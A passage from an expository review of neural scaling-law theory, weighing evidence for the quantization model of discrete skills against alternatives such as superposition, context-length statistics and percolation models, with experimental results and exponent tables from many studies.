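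To test whether this happened simply because four-bit parity is harder than two-bit parity, Liu and colleagues replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but shares no bits with the other two tasks. The network learned this task much later than the original third task, so it had in some way built on the parts it already knew when learning the original.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested a larger composite. They let several control bits be on at once, with the answer being the parity of all the positions in the corresponding puzzles. They used 64 task bits and four basic puzzles, each with four positions that no other puzzle used, so the composite task with all four control bits on was a 16-bit parity. Each batch held 2,000 examples of every task, so the composite was as frequent as each of its parts.

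The networks learned the basic puzzles first. Only a fifth of their training examples were composite, but 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons went on to learn the composite task within 2 billion examples, and those that succeeded usually needed no more than 200 million. None of 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

The size of the search explains much of this difference. There are about 5 × 10^14 ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that already has the four basic answers only has to compute their parity, which is a four-bit problem. The first hidden layer could compute these answers and the second could combine them.

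Depth helped. Of 40 networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, 19 learned the composite, and they took longer. With 361 neurons in that layer, which gives about as many parameters as the two-layer network, the number fell to 16. But even the single-layer networks did better when the training data included the basic puzzles, so some of the benefit of those puzzles must come from something other than combining first-layer results in a second layer.

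Frequency has almost no bearing on the order of learning in this experiment. All five tasks are equally common, yet the network can barely learn one of them until it knows the other four. A composite skill can therefore appear late and suddenly without being rare. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call the setup fairly contrived and doubt that the effect is always so strong in practice. The networks also trained on the composite task directly, so the experiment measures how fast they learn a combination but doesn't test whether they can handle one they have never seen.

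Parity is an extreme case because learning only some of the parts does not reduce the loss. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* describes a less extreme case, in which the answer is 0 if two parity bits are both 1, and is 1 otherwise. A network that can compute neither bit can still favor 1, which is right three times out of four, for a loss of 0.81 bits. If it can compute one of the bits, it can determine the answer when that bit is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so its average loss is half a bit. In the experiment, which had 32 such tasks, the loss on one of them leveled off near half a bit, then dropped to almost zero when the network learned the second part. Whether a composite skill improves in steps or all at once therefore depends on how its parts combine.

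The paper replaces frequency order with a more general rule, in which the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network can already do, divided by its frequency. Learning a prerequisite makes the skills that build on it less difficult, but a network may learn a composite task directly if the task is common enough. Networks learned the prerequisites first when composite tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as their prerequisites, but learned most of the composites first when these were five times as frequent. The order therefore depends on the mix of training data as well as the logical structure of the tasks.

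### Why larger models keep rare tasks

In the quantization model, larger networks do better because they have room for more quanta. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, asked how larger networks make room for rare tasks. They started with an artificial mixture of 32 tasks, each of which a small network could represent. For each task, the network has to reproduce a set of input features, some stronger than others, and all the information passes through a shared layer of limited width.

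The best network of width N provably keeps the N features with the highest utility, defined as the frequency of the task times the strength of the feature. Suppose a task's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, and a feature's strength to 1/rank², where the feature is ranked within its task. The third feature of the most common task then has a relative utility of 1/9, so the network keeps it before the first feature of the tenth task, which has 1/10. The tenth task gets its first feature only at width 13, and the rarest task at a width of about 45. Common tasks with many features can therefore crowd out rare ones. In the original quantization model, by contrast, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and every skill takes up the same space.

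The same competition affects training. Common tasks produce strong gradients while the network still has useful features of them to learn, and these gradients can undo what it has just learned about a rare task. A wide network has room for the common features, so the gradients from common tasks fade once it has learned them, and what it learned about the rare task lasts until the next example of that task.

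To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then supplied the missing examples all at once to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Small networks learned some of the task after each burst and lost nearly all of it before the next, while large networks kept more and built on it. Longer gaps harmed small networks more than large ones.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the test with language models. They trained versions of OLMo, an open family of models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and added two artificial tasks. Both tasks used 100 random tokens from the vocabulary. In one, the model had to compare two tokens according to a hidden order. In the other, it had to treat them as numbers and add them in modular arithmetic, where counting starts again at zero after a fixed number, as on a clock.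 Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half of them reserved for testing. The frequency of task examples in training ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies and did better on held-out examples, so they were not simply memorizing. Modular addition was harder, and only the larger models learned to generalize on it, at the higher frequencies. Spacing again made a difference, as supplying 100 comparison examples every 100 batches led to a higher loss on the task than supplying one in every batch, although the total was the same. Small gaps had almost no effect. The quantization model can't account for the effect of spacing because it includes only how often a skill comes up.

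The gradients fit the proposed explanation. Huang and colleagues took the neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured how far the gradients from ordinary text overlapped with the task's own gradient, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the 20-million-parameter model, the overlap averaged 0.10 and varied by about as much from batch to batch, so unrelated text kept changing the neurons the task relied on. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was below 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02. The language-model experiments varied how often the tasks appeared but not their difficulty, so the evidence that larger models also favour complex tasks comes mainly from the artificial mixture.

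## Is the knowledge of real language models made of separate skills?

In a parity experiment, the control bits identify which skill each example needs. Ordinary text has no such labels, so researchers have to infer the skills from the loss on individual tokens, from gradients, or from the order in which models learn to pass simple tests. Their results support a modest version of the quantization model, in which predictions of different tokens improve at different times and models acquire abilities in a fairly stable order. The evidence that these abilities consist of indivisible units is much weaker.

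### Loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from the network's internal numbers. They ran the models on about 10 million tokens of test text and recorded each model's loss on every token.

The Pythia losses did not split into one group near zero and another near one bit, as losses on the parity puzzles did. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens, but these tokens added little to the average loss. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the correct token a probability between 1/1,024 and 1/32.

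On some tokens, the loss fell sharply between one model size and the next and barely changed otherwise. On most tokens, it fell gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the sharp curves as monogenic, meaning that a single quantum accounts for the drop, and the gradual ones as polygenic, meaning that several quanta each lower the loss a little at different scales.

This reading fits almost any curve. Suppose the loss on a token falls evenly from 4 nats to 2 across the seven models. Six quanta that each lower the loss by a third of a nat would explain the decline, but so would sixty smaller ones or a process with no steps. If a sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline counts as many, no falling curve can contradict the theory. Testing it requires a way to identify a token's quanta other than by the shape of its loss curve.

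Michaud and colleagues note that the two labels presuppose the quantization hypothesis. They say that universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Even the sharp drops are uncertain, because they had only one training run per model size and a drop could be noise. Each model is also, on average, 2.6 times the size of the next smaller one, so a gradual improvement between the two could look sudden.

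The average loss provides a separate check, because the theory relates the exponents for parameters, training steps and data. Given the parameter exponent of 0.083 measured on Pythia, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps. The measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06, so these models improved more slowly than predicted, whereas the parity networks had improved faster. Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 they reported. But the data exponent of 0.366 from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit would require a parameter exponent of 0.58. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and found them too messy to determine whether the predicted relation holds.

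### When individual tokens improve

A much larger experiment has since addressed the worry about noise. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They tracked the loss on each token of a fixed test set through training and fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

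loss at step t = final loss + Δ / (1 + e^(λ(t − c)))

Here Δ is the size of the drop, λ its sharpness and c its midpoint, which they call the token's learning time. In three runs with different random seeds, the loss on a given token fell at about the same time and in much the same way. Chance in training is therefore unlikely to explain the drops, at least when loss is plotted against training time.

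The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, with learning times roughly following a power law. When Wang and colleagues aligned the tokens' loss curves by learning time, the drops looked very similar. They then replaced each token's curve with the average curve, shifted to that token's learning time, and added up the results. The sum closely matched the rate at which the overall loss had fallen. So the shape of the overall curve depends mainly on when tokens improve, and much less on how each one improves.

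The same procedure worked when they varied the amount of data instead, in 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens. It also worked across 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens.

Wang and colleagues used learning times to speed up training. They estimated these times for a billion candidate tokens and selected texts with many tokens that a small model would learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they gave those texts more weight from step 2,000 onward, the loss on test text fell 11% faster.

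This is good evidence that, in real language models, a smooth average can hide improvements that happen at different times. It is less informative about quanta. An S-shaped curve has only one drop, so the fit captures the main drop and misses smaller ones before or after it. With a low λ, the curve can also describe a gradual decline. Learning times don't identify skills either, because Hutter's memorizing learner would also learn different tokens at different times.

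The similar shapes are evidence about how skills are learned. In Wang and colleagues' approximation, a drop late in training takes no longer than an early one. This matches the Domino model's equal learning times better than Nam and colleagues' version of the 1/p_j rule, which it matches poorly because later skills under that rule also take longer to go from 10% to 90%. The fits also allowed for tokens whose loss rises during training. The original quantization model does not explain these tokens, since it assumes that learning another quantum never makes a prediction worse.

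### Separating the skills behind one token

If a token is polygenic, it should be possible to separate the contributions of its quanta. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, attempted this by splitting up the changes in a token's loss. Each training step moves the network's parameters in many directions at once, and the movement along any one of them changes the loss on a token by roughly

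slope of the token's loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate loss curve for each token and direction. Two skills that develop along different directions can then show up as two separate drops, even if the token's total loss falls smoothly.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the average loss curved most strongly at successive points in training. For each direction, they grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

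They first tried this on a model with 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves recovered their positions, such as hundreds or tens, but not carrying, the skill of adding a 1 from the previous column. Only 51% of the digits in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% when they used the separate curves. Carrying is a convincing case because the researchers knew in advance which digits required it, so the label did not depend on the shape of the curve.

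They then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of 26 directions along which the loss fell, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one group, for example, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The model improved on several of these groups at particular moments, while their total loss fell smoothly.

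The evidence for sudden learning is weaker than the evidence for separate skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a "breakthrough" to the point where a curve bends most sharply, but even a gently bending curve has such a point. Their count of hidden breakthroughs therefore depends on when the sharpest bends occur, not on how sharp they are. The choice of directions also matters, and they consider the best choice an open question. So far they have tested only small models, because the calculations take a lot of computing power and require very frequent snapshots of the network.

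For some of the groups, the loss also changed in opposite ways. Along one direction, it fell for noun phrases that restate the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", but rose for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. The decreases were generally larger than the increases. Still, learning here looks like a compromise between competing uses of the same parameters, which is closer to the overlapping directions in the Geometry model than to a list of independent quanta.

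### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues had earlier tried to find quanta in a finished model. They reasoned that if a network uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, the losses on those tokens should depend on the same parameters in similar ways. The two gradients should then point in similar directions. Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, has five steps:

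1. Take the smallest Pythia model and select 10,000 tokens that it predicts with a loss below 0.1 nats, or a probability above about 90%. Leave out tokens that the model could predict by copying a sequence from earlier in the text.
2. For each token, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters in the network's main layers, and scale it to length one.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients, about 50 million pairs in all, and convert it into a similarity score.
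4. Divide the tokens into a chosen number of clusters, such as 400, with spectral clustering, a method that tries to keep similar items together and dissimilar ones apart.
5. Read the tokens in each cluster and look for what they have in common.

Many of the clusters, though not all, had a recognizable theme. One consisted of places where the model had to continue a numbered sequence. It contained many different numbers, so the tokens shared a rule and not just an answer. Most clusters involved a single token, though usually for a consistent reason. In a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained the comma after phrases such as "A few moments later".

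The method assigns each token to one cluster and so treats it as monogenic, although Michaud and colleagues had concluded that most tokens are polygenic. They chose tokens with very low loss partly because they expected those to be monogenic more often. But such tokens contribute little to the average loss, so the clusters provide little information about the tokens that matter most for the scaling law.

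Michaud and colleagues then used the clusters to test the theory's central assumption about frequencies. If clusters correspond to quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as use frequencies do, with an exponent of −(α + 1). The Pythia loss curve gives α = 0.083, which predicts a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot. They repeated the clustering with different numbers of clusters and drew the upper boundary of all the resulting curves, which had a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000.

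To test the accuracy of such a measurement, they ran the clustering on artificial gradients with known frequencies. The errors were around 0.2, and they think the uncertainty in the language-model result is at least that large. They also tried the full method on a network that had learned the 500 parity puzzles, and it returned a slope of about −1.1, compared with the true slope of −1.4.

The measured slope is therefore compatible with the prediction, but its uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the excess loss would take about five times as many quanta if α were 0.44, and over 30 million times as many if it were 0.04. Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter exponent implies a slope of −1.34, which is closer to the measurement than the predicted −1.08. The error on the parity data was also larger than 0.2, and it made the slope too shallow. If the same bias affected the language-model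 result, the true slope would be steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction. The clustering is more useful for finding recognizable behaviors than for measuring how often a model uses them.

### Features as candidate quanta

In a January 2026 essay, Michaud reassessed his theory and considered whether the features a network learns could be its quanta. A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that appears when the input has a certain property, such as being written in French. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. This dictionary resembles the theory's list of quanta, and researchers can easily count how often each entry is active. Several entries can be active on the same token, so this approach does not require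 tokens to be monogenic.

Michaud discusses a difficulty called feature splitting. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same network, a feature from a smaller dictionary may split into several narrower ones. For example, a feature for French text might split into separate features for French recipes and French legal documents. If features keep splitting as the dictionary grows, it is unclear which of them are indivisible, and their frequencies depend on the dictionary size the researchers chose. Gradient clustering has the same problem with the number of clusters.

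The essay also considers curved feature manifolds, which are families of related patterns that lie along a curve or surface. For instance, language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle. One could count the whole circle as one quantum or each day as a separate one. If the quantity is continuous, such as a date or a position in a line of text, a network could represent it more and more precisely without acquiring the skill at any particular moment.

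Michaud is also concerned that some mechanisms are common but hard to learn, so an order based on frequency puts them too early. A likely example is induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Michaud and colleagues left tokens that can be predicted this way out of their clustering, partly because they were so common. Yet Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that the sudden drop in loss that accompanies induction is not the first drop in training.

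*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* makes a skill's learning time proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. This rule can accommodate common skills that models learn late. But without an independent measure of difficulty, one could explain any order of learning by calling the late skills difficult, and the theory would again be hard to refute.

The paper makes some progress toward such a measure, but only on a very restricted language task. The researchers trained a small transformer on 300 examples to turn numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". At successive points in training, they measured how much the average parameter update helped each prediction. They then looked for groups of predictions that benefited at the same times, and found 13 candidate quanta. A simplified model built from these quanta matched the original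 model's most likely next word 84.7% of the time.

In a finer breakdown into 22 candidate quanta, those that appeared later tended to be used in fewer predictions and to involve changes in more parts of the network, as the rule would suggest. However, the number of parts changed is only a rough measure of difficulty. The method also treats each prediction as either using a quantum or not, so it could not have found that the skills were continuous. The researchers say they have not yet tested the framework on natural language or large language models, and still need to check whether the same units recur in different runs.

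### Do different models learn in the same order?

Researchers can study the order in which models learn skills without first settling what a quantum is. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* proposes the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that language models acquire skills in a stable order and learn the parts of a composite task before the whole. The study compared ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 training snapshots of each.

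They wrote 91 tests. The 53 simple ones included copying a string, changing "run" to "running", naming a country's capital and translating a word. The 38 composite ones mostly chained such operations, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and reversing the letters to get "olleh". A model counted as having acquired a task at the first snapshot where its accuracy passed a fixed threshold, usually 80%.

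The order was similar across models. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early, followed by changes of case, word forms and then translation. Many of the composite tasks came late. Amber, which was trained mainly on ordinary text, and Crystal, a model of the same size trained with an emphasis on code, had a correlation of 0.87. If frequency in the training data alone determined the order, these two models might have differed more, although copying is presumably more common than translation in both datasets.

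The agreement depends on how one defines acquisition. When the researchers instead counted a task as acquired once a model reached 80% of its own best score on it, the average correlation dropped to 0.50, and for one pair it was only 0.08. They argue that this definition is misleading because a weak model can reach 80% of a poor score without being able to do the task. That objection is reasonable, but a fixed threshold has its own bias, since all the tasks that a model never learned tie for last place. Part of the agreement therefore reflects which tasks are too hard, rather than the order in which models learn the others.

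Composite tasks usually followed their parts, though with many exceptions:

| Order of acquisition | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Composite no earlier than its parts | 54 | 71% |
| Composite earlier than one part | 19 | 25% |
| Composite earlier than both parts | 3 | 4% |

Even the 71% does not prove that models build composite skills out of simple ones. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, and its errors on the two steps are independent. It gets both right only 72% of the time, so it passes the 80% threshold on each part but not on the composite. An improving model would therefore pass on the parts first even if practice on them did not help it learn the combination. The parity experiments tested directly whether such practice helps, by also training networks on the composite task alone.

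The three exceptions, in which a composite came before both of its parts, all involved finding a first letter. The simple task required the first letter of a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composites required the first letter of a single word. The simple task may therefore have been harder than the corresponding step in the composites. Researchers decide which skills a composite task depends on when they design the tests, but a model may solve the task another way.

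In a further experiment, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity over the prompts it answered correctly on each task to get a fingerprint of the task. They then predicted how accuracy on a composite task had developed during training from the learning curves of tasks with similar fingerprints. Across 26 composite tasks, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model, and were off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. Because a fingerprint requires correct answers, the method cannot forecast an ability that the model does not yet have.

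When the researchers used only simple tasks for these predictions, the average error rose by another 13.5 percentage points. The learning curves of composite tasks thus share something that the simple tasks do not capture, which the researchers call a composition bottleneck. This may be because chaining operations is itself a skill, which a model may still lack after learning each operation separately.

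## Do scaling laws require skills whose frequencies follow a power law?

Even if language models learn separate skills, the quantization model explains the power law in their loss only if the frequencies with which the skills are used also follow a power law. Nobody has measured these frequencies precisely, so the evidence for this premise is indirect. The theory can be tested because it predicts how the exponents for parameters and data are related. But several other theories can explain the same loss curves without assuming power-law frequencies.

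### Comparing the exponents

In the quantization model, if the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data is α/(α+1), so loss should always fall more slowly with data than with parameters. The 2020 fits by Kaplan and colleagues show the opposite, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues found a larger exponent for parameters, as the model predicts, but when Besiroglu and colleagues refit the same runs, the exponent for data was larger.

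More recent fits also disagree. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) repeated the refit and trained small transformers on web text. *Olmo Hybrid* compares a transformer with a recurrent network at sizes up to about a billion parameters. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent predicted from the first |
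|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Same runs, refitted by Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| *Olmo Hybrid*, transformer | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| *Olmo Hybrid*, recurrent network | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, 2 layers, standard recipe | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, 2 layers, μP | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
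| Barkeshli and colleagues, 4 layers, μP | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In every row, the data exponent is higher than predicted, though sometimes only slightly. The last three rows come from similar web text, but the order of the exponents reversed when Barkeshli and colleagues used μP, a recipe for adjusting a network's starting values and learning rates to its width. They also changed the batch size and the length of the text sequences, so μP may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, the exponents depend on more than the frequencies of skills in the text.

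The measured exponents also depend on how researchers fit the curve. Liu (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, points out that the early fits had no constant for the entropy of the text, which biased their exponents. Michaud and colleagues left out this constant when they measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that including it changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. If α is about 0.16, halving the excess loss takes about 76 times as many quanta, instead of 4,200 times as many. The predicted slope for the sizes of the gradient clusters also becomes −1.16, which is closer to the measured −1.24.

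Even when the fit includes a constant, the exponents are unstable. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' runs separately for each model size and got data exponents of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. In *Olmo Hybrid*, the confidence intervals are so wide that the exponents for the different architectures are statistically indistinguishable.

A clear violation of the predicted relation wouldn't refute the premise about frequencies, because the relation also assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. If the capacity needed for the jth quantum instead grows as j^0.67, a list with α = 0.58 gives a data exponent of 0.37 and a parameter exponent of 0.35, as in the refit. The data exponent is larger whenever the growth exponent exceeds α. Agreement with the relation is equally weak evidence for the premise, since a theory that fixes both exponents at one third fits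 Hoffmann and colleagues' values about as well.

### Power laws from data without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues tested directly whether the data must contain a power law. They made a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, so that each node had about 13 neighbors. A simulated walker started at a node and repeatedly moved to a neighbor chosen at random. The sequence of visited nodes served as text, with each node as a token, and transformers learned to predict the next one. (This graph only generates sequences and has no connection with Arora and Goyal's skill graph.)

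The best possible prediction gives equal probability to each neighbor of the current node, so a network has to learn which nodes are neighbors. Neither the nodes' frequencies nor the probabilities of moving between them follow a power law. If learning one node's neighbors counts as a quantum, all the quanta are about equally common. Under the quantization model, the network would then learn them at around the same time, which would not produce a long power-law decline in loss.

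Yet the loss followed a power law plus a constant in both parameters and data, with mean exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best-fitting exponential curves had mean squared errors about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

Existing theory can explain part of this result. A program that simply counted the moves between nodes would estimate their probabilities more accurately as it saw more moves, because the noise would average out. Its excess loss would fall as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1, whatever the frequencies. The measured exponent of 0.75 means a slower fall, and Barkeshli and colleagues don't derive it. They suggest that power laws might develop in the network's internal activity even if the data contain none.

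The exponents for text are much lower, so noise and random walks may not explain them. To see how they change as data become more like language, Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, all with μP, on increasingly realistic sequences:

| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Tokens drawn using only the previous token, with probabilities from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
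| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The structure of the data therefore affects the exponents, at least in networks this small, but it is unclear whether power-law frequencies are the part that matters. Barkeshli and colleagues tested a graph in which the number of links per node followed a power law, so that a few nodes had very many, and got results similar to those for the ordinary random graph. They warn that the random-walk results depended on careful tuning of the training settings.

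So a power law in the loss is not, by itself, evidence for a power law in skill frequencies. The quantization model may still be right about language, where word frequencies, at least, do follow a power law. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) attributes the scaling law to discrete patterns with Zipf-like frequencies. But it assumes both the patterns and their frequencies, so its derivation can't show that either exists in text.

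### Features that share the same space

A network of limited width may be able to store every skill imperfectly instead of keeping some and dropping the rest. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this possibility in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a small artificial network. Its inputs consisted of up to 10,240 features, each present with its own probability and at a random strength. The network had to compress each input into a much shorter list of numbers, whose length is the network's width, and then reconstruct the input from that list.

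With weak superposition, the network represents the most common features as directions at right angles to each other in the compressed space and leaves out the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the omitted features, as in the quantization model, and follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

With strong superposition, the network represents all the features, but their directions overlap, so each one interferes slightly with reading the others. When there are many more directions than dimensions, the best achievable squared overlap between two of them is about 1/width, or roughly 0.001 at a width of 1,000 and half that at 2,000. This geometry makes the loss fall as 1/width.

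Liu, Liu and Gore switched between the two cases with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks a network's parameters. Negative weight decay pushed the representation of every feature towards full strength. With strong superposition, the loss was close to 1/width whether the frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law. But for steep power laws, the least common features account for most of the error, and the exponent again depends on the frequencies.

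They also examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition, with losses consistent with 1/width scaling. This is some evidence that real models don't keep only the top n items on a list. But the artificial network has none of the transformer's layers for processing information. It shows how a model might store many words or concepts, but little about how a model learns a procedure such as addition.

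Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined this result with two others to propose

loss = floor + a₁/time^(1/3) + a₂/width + a₃/depth

where depth is the number of layers and time is the number of training steps, weighted by the learning rate. The depth term comes from many similar layers averaging out one another's errors. The time term comes from softmax, the function that converts a network's raw scores into probabilities. When one token is nearly certain, the network has to keep widening the gap between its score and the others, but the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves. Training therefore slows down as a power law whatever the frequencies of the skills.

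The number of parameters, N, grows roughly as width² × depth. In the best-shaped networks, depth grows in proportion to width, so N grows as the cube of the width and 1/width becomes N^(−1/3). If the model sees each token once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, D, which gives D^(−1/3). Liu fitted the formula with free exponents to about 200 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and got 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, all close to the predicted values.

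A similar mechanism may operate in attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use. Attention also relies on softmax. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that in simple models, one softmax layer with sharply concentrated outputs was enough to make the overall loss fall as a power law with an exponent of one third.

Liu and Gore conclude that changes in data or architecture mostly alter the constants, not the exponents. *Olmo Hybrid* reaches the same conclusion for architectures by extending the quantization model so that some architectures need more parameters and examples for certain skills. Comparing architectures therefore doesn't help to choose between the two theories, but comparing datasets does, because only the quantization model ties the exponents to skill frequencies. Barkeshli and colleagues found data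 exponents from 0.41 to 0.75, and *Olmo Hybrid* reports exponents near 0.22. Both results count against a universal exponent of one third.

The theories also differ on repeated text. If training time limits a model, it can keep improving by training on the same text again, provided the text is varied enough. In the quantization model, repetition can't supply new examples of a rare skill. Xu and colleagues tuned the number of passes for each combination of model and amount of text, and more unique text still lowered the loss, especially for larger models. This result favors the quantization model, but they used at most 400 million unique tokens, which may be too little to meet Liu and Gore's condition that the text be varied enough.

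Strong superposition complicates the idea of discrete skills, because a wider network represents all features a little better instead of adding new ones, even if the features are distinct in the data. Liu compares a language model to a bottle of compressed gases, and a simple linear model, which learns the most important features first until it has no room left, to a basket that holds only so many bricks. If this picture of language models is right, an ability that appears abruptly with model size needs another explanation, such as all-or-nothing scoring or a procedure that works only when several parts are accurate enough.

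### Using more of the preceding text

More data might also lower the loss by allowing a model to use words from further back. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the data exponent from two measurements of this kind:

1. The next token becomes easier to predict as the reader sees more preceding text. With n preceding tokens, the remaining excess uncertainty falls as n^(−γ).
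2. Tokens further apart are more weakly related. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β).

A model can learn to use a correlation only if it stands out from the random noise in its training data. In a set of D tokens, that noise is about D^(−1/2). The greatest usable distance is therefore where n^(−β) equals D^(−1/2), which gives n = D^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its excess loss is proportional to n^(−γ), or

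excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1. Correlations between tokens 100 apart are then a tenth as strong as those between tokens 10 apart, and detecting them requires a hundred times as much text. With γ = 0.325, that extra text cuts the excess loss roughly in half.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured the 0.325 on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and got 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers of two common designs from scratch on different amounts of each text. The slopes of the loss curves matched the predictions well, particularly for models that could process longer passages. The researchers had not adjusted any constant in the formula for the exponent to fit the curves.

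Cagnetta and colleagues also measured the loss separately for predictions with different amounts of preceding text. The curves looked quite different, but rescaling them with the measured γ and β brought them approximately onto one curve. This is a more demanding test than matching a single slope. Raw counts cannot give the uncertainty for long passages, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models. This is a weakness because the estimate could partly reflect how such models learn, although three model designs gave consistent values on TinyStories.

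Their theory does need power laws in the data, but these concern distance within the text, not the frequencies of skills. It contains no list of skills. Discrete skills could still exist, and even a common skill could appear late if it depends on distant words, because the model needs enough data to use words that far back. The theory covers only scaling with data and gives no exponent for parameters.

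The benefit of using more context can't be the only source of power laws either. Barkeshli and colleagues found a power law for random walks, where the current node contains all the useful information about the next one, so earlier nodes don't help predict it.

### Separate clusters or one smooth surface

Other theories explain scaling without discrete skills by treating learning as fitting a smooth surface to scattered points. If the data effectively vary in only a few dimensions, more points bring the fit closer to the true surface, and the error falls as a power law whose exponent is smaller when there are more dimensions. Brill's percolation model, summarized in *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution*, yields both this explanation and the quantization model from one description of the data.

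Percolation theory is the branch of physics that studies clusters formed at random. In a percolation model of data, a grid covers every possible input, most of which never occur in practice. Each point belongs to the real data with probability p, independently of the others, and neighboring data points form a cluster. Similar inputs within a cluster have similar answers, but knowledge of one cluster doesn't help with another.

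Above a critical value of p, one cluster spans the whole grid and dominates the data, so learning mainly means approximating a smooth function on that cluster. When p is near the critical value but no such cluster exists, the data consist of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Each cluster is then a subtask with its own frequency, much like a quantum. Whether knowledge comes in discrete pieces therefore depends on how densely the real data fill the space of possible inputs.

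Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, studied the case exactly at the critical value, which is about 1/(2d − 1) in a grid with a large number of dimensions d, or 0.5% for 100 dimensions. At this value, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), and each cluster is a four-dimensional fractal, an irregular shape with similar structure at every scale.

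These sizes don't fit the original quantization formulas directly. If the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), the size of the jth largest falls only as j^(−2/3), but the quantization model requires frequencies that fall faster than 1/j. In the critical percolation model, a large share of the data always lies in small clusters, so a learner that mastered only the largest ones would keep failing on that share.

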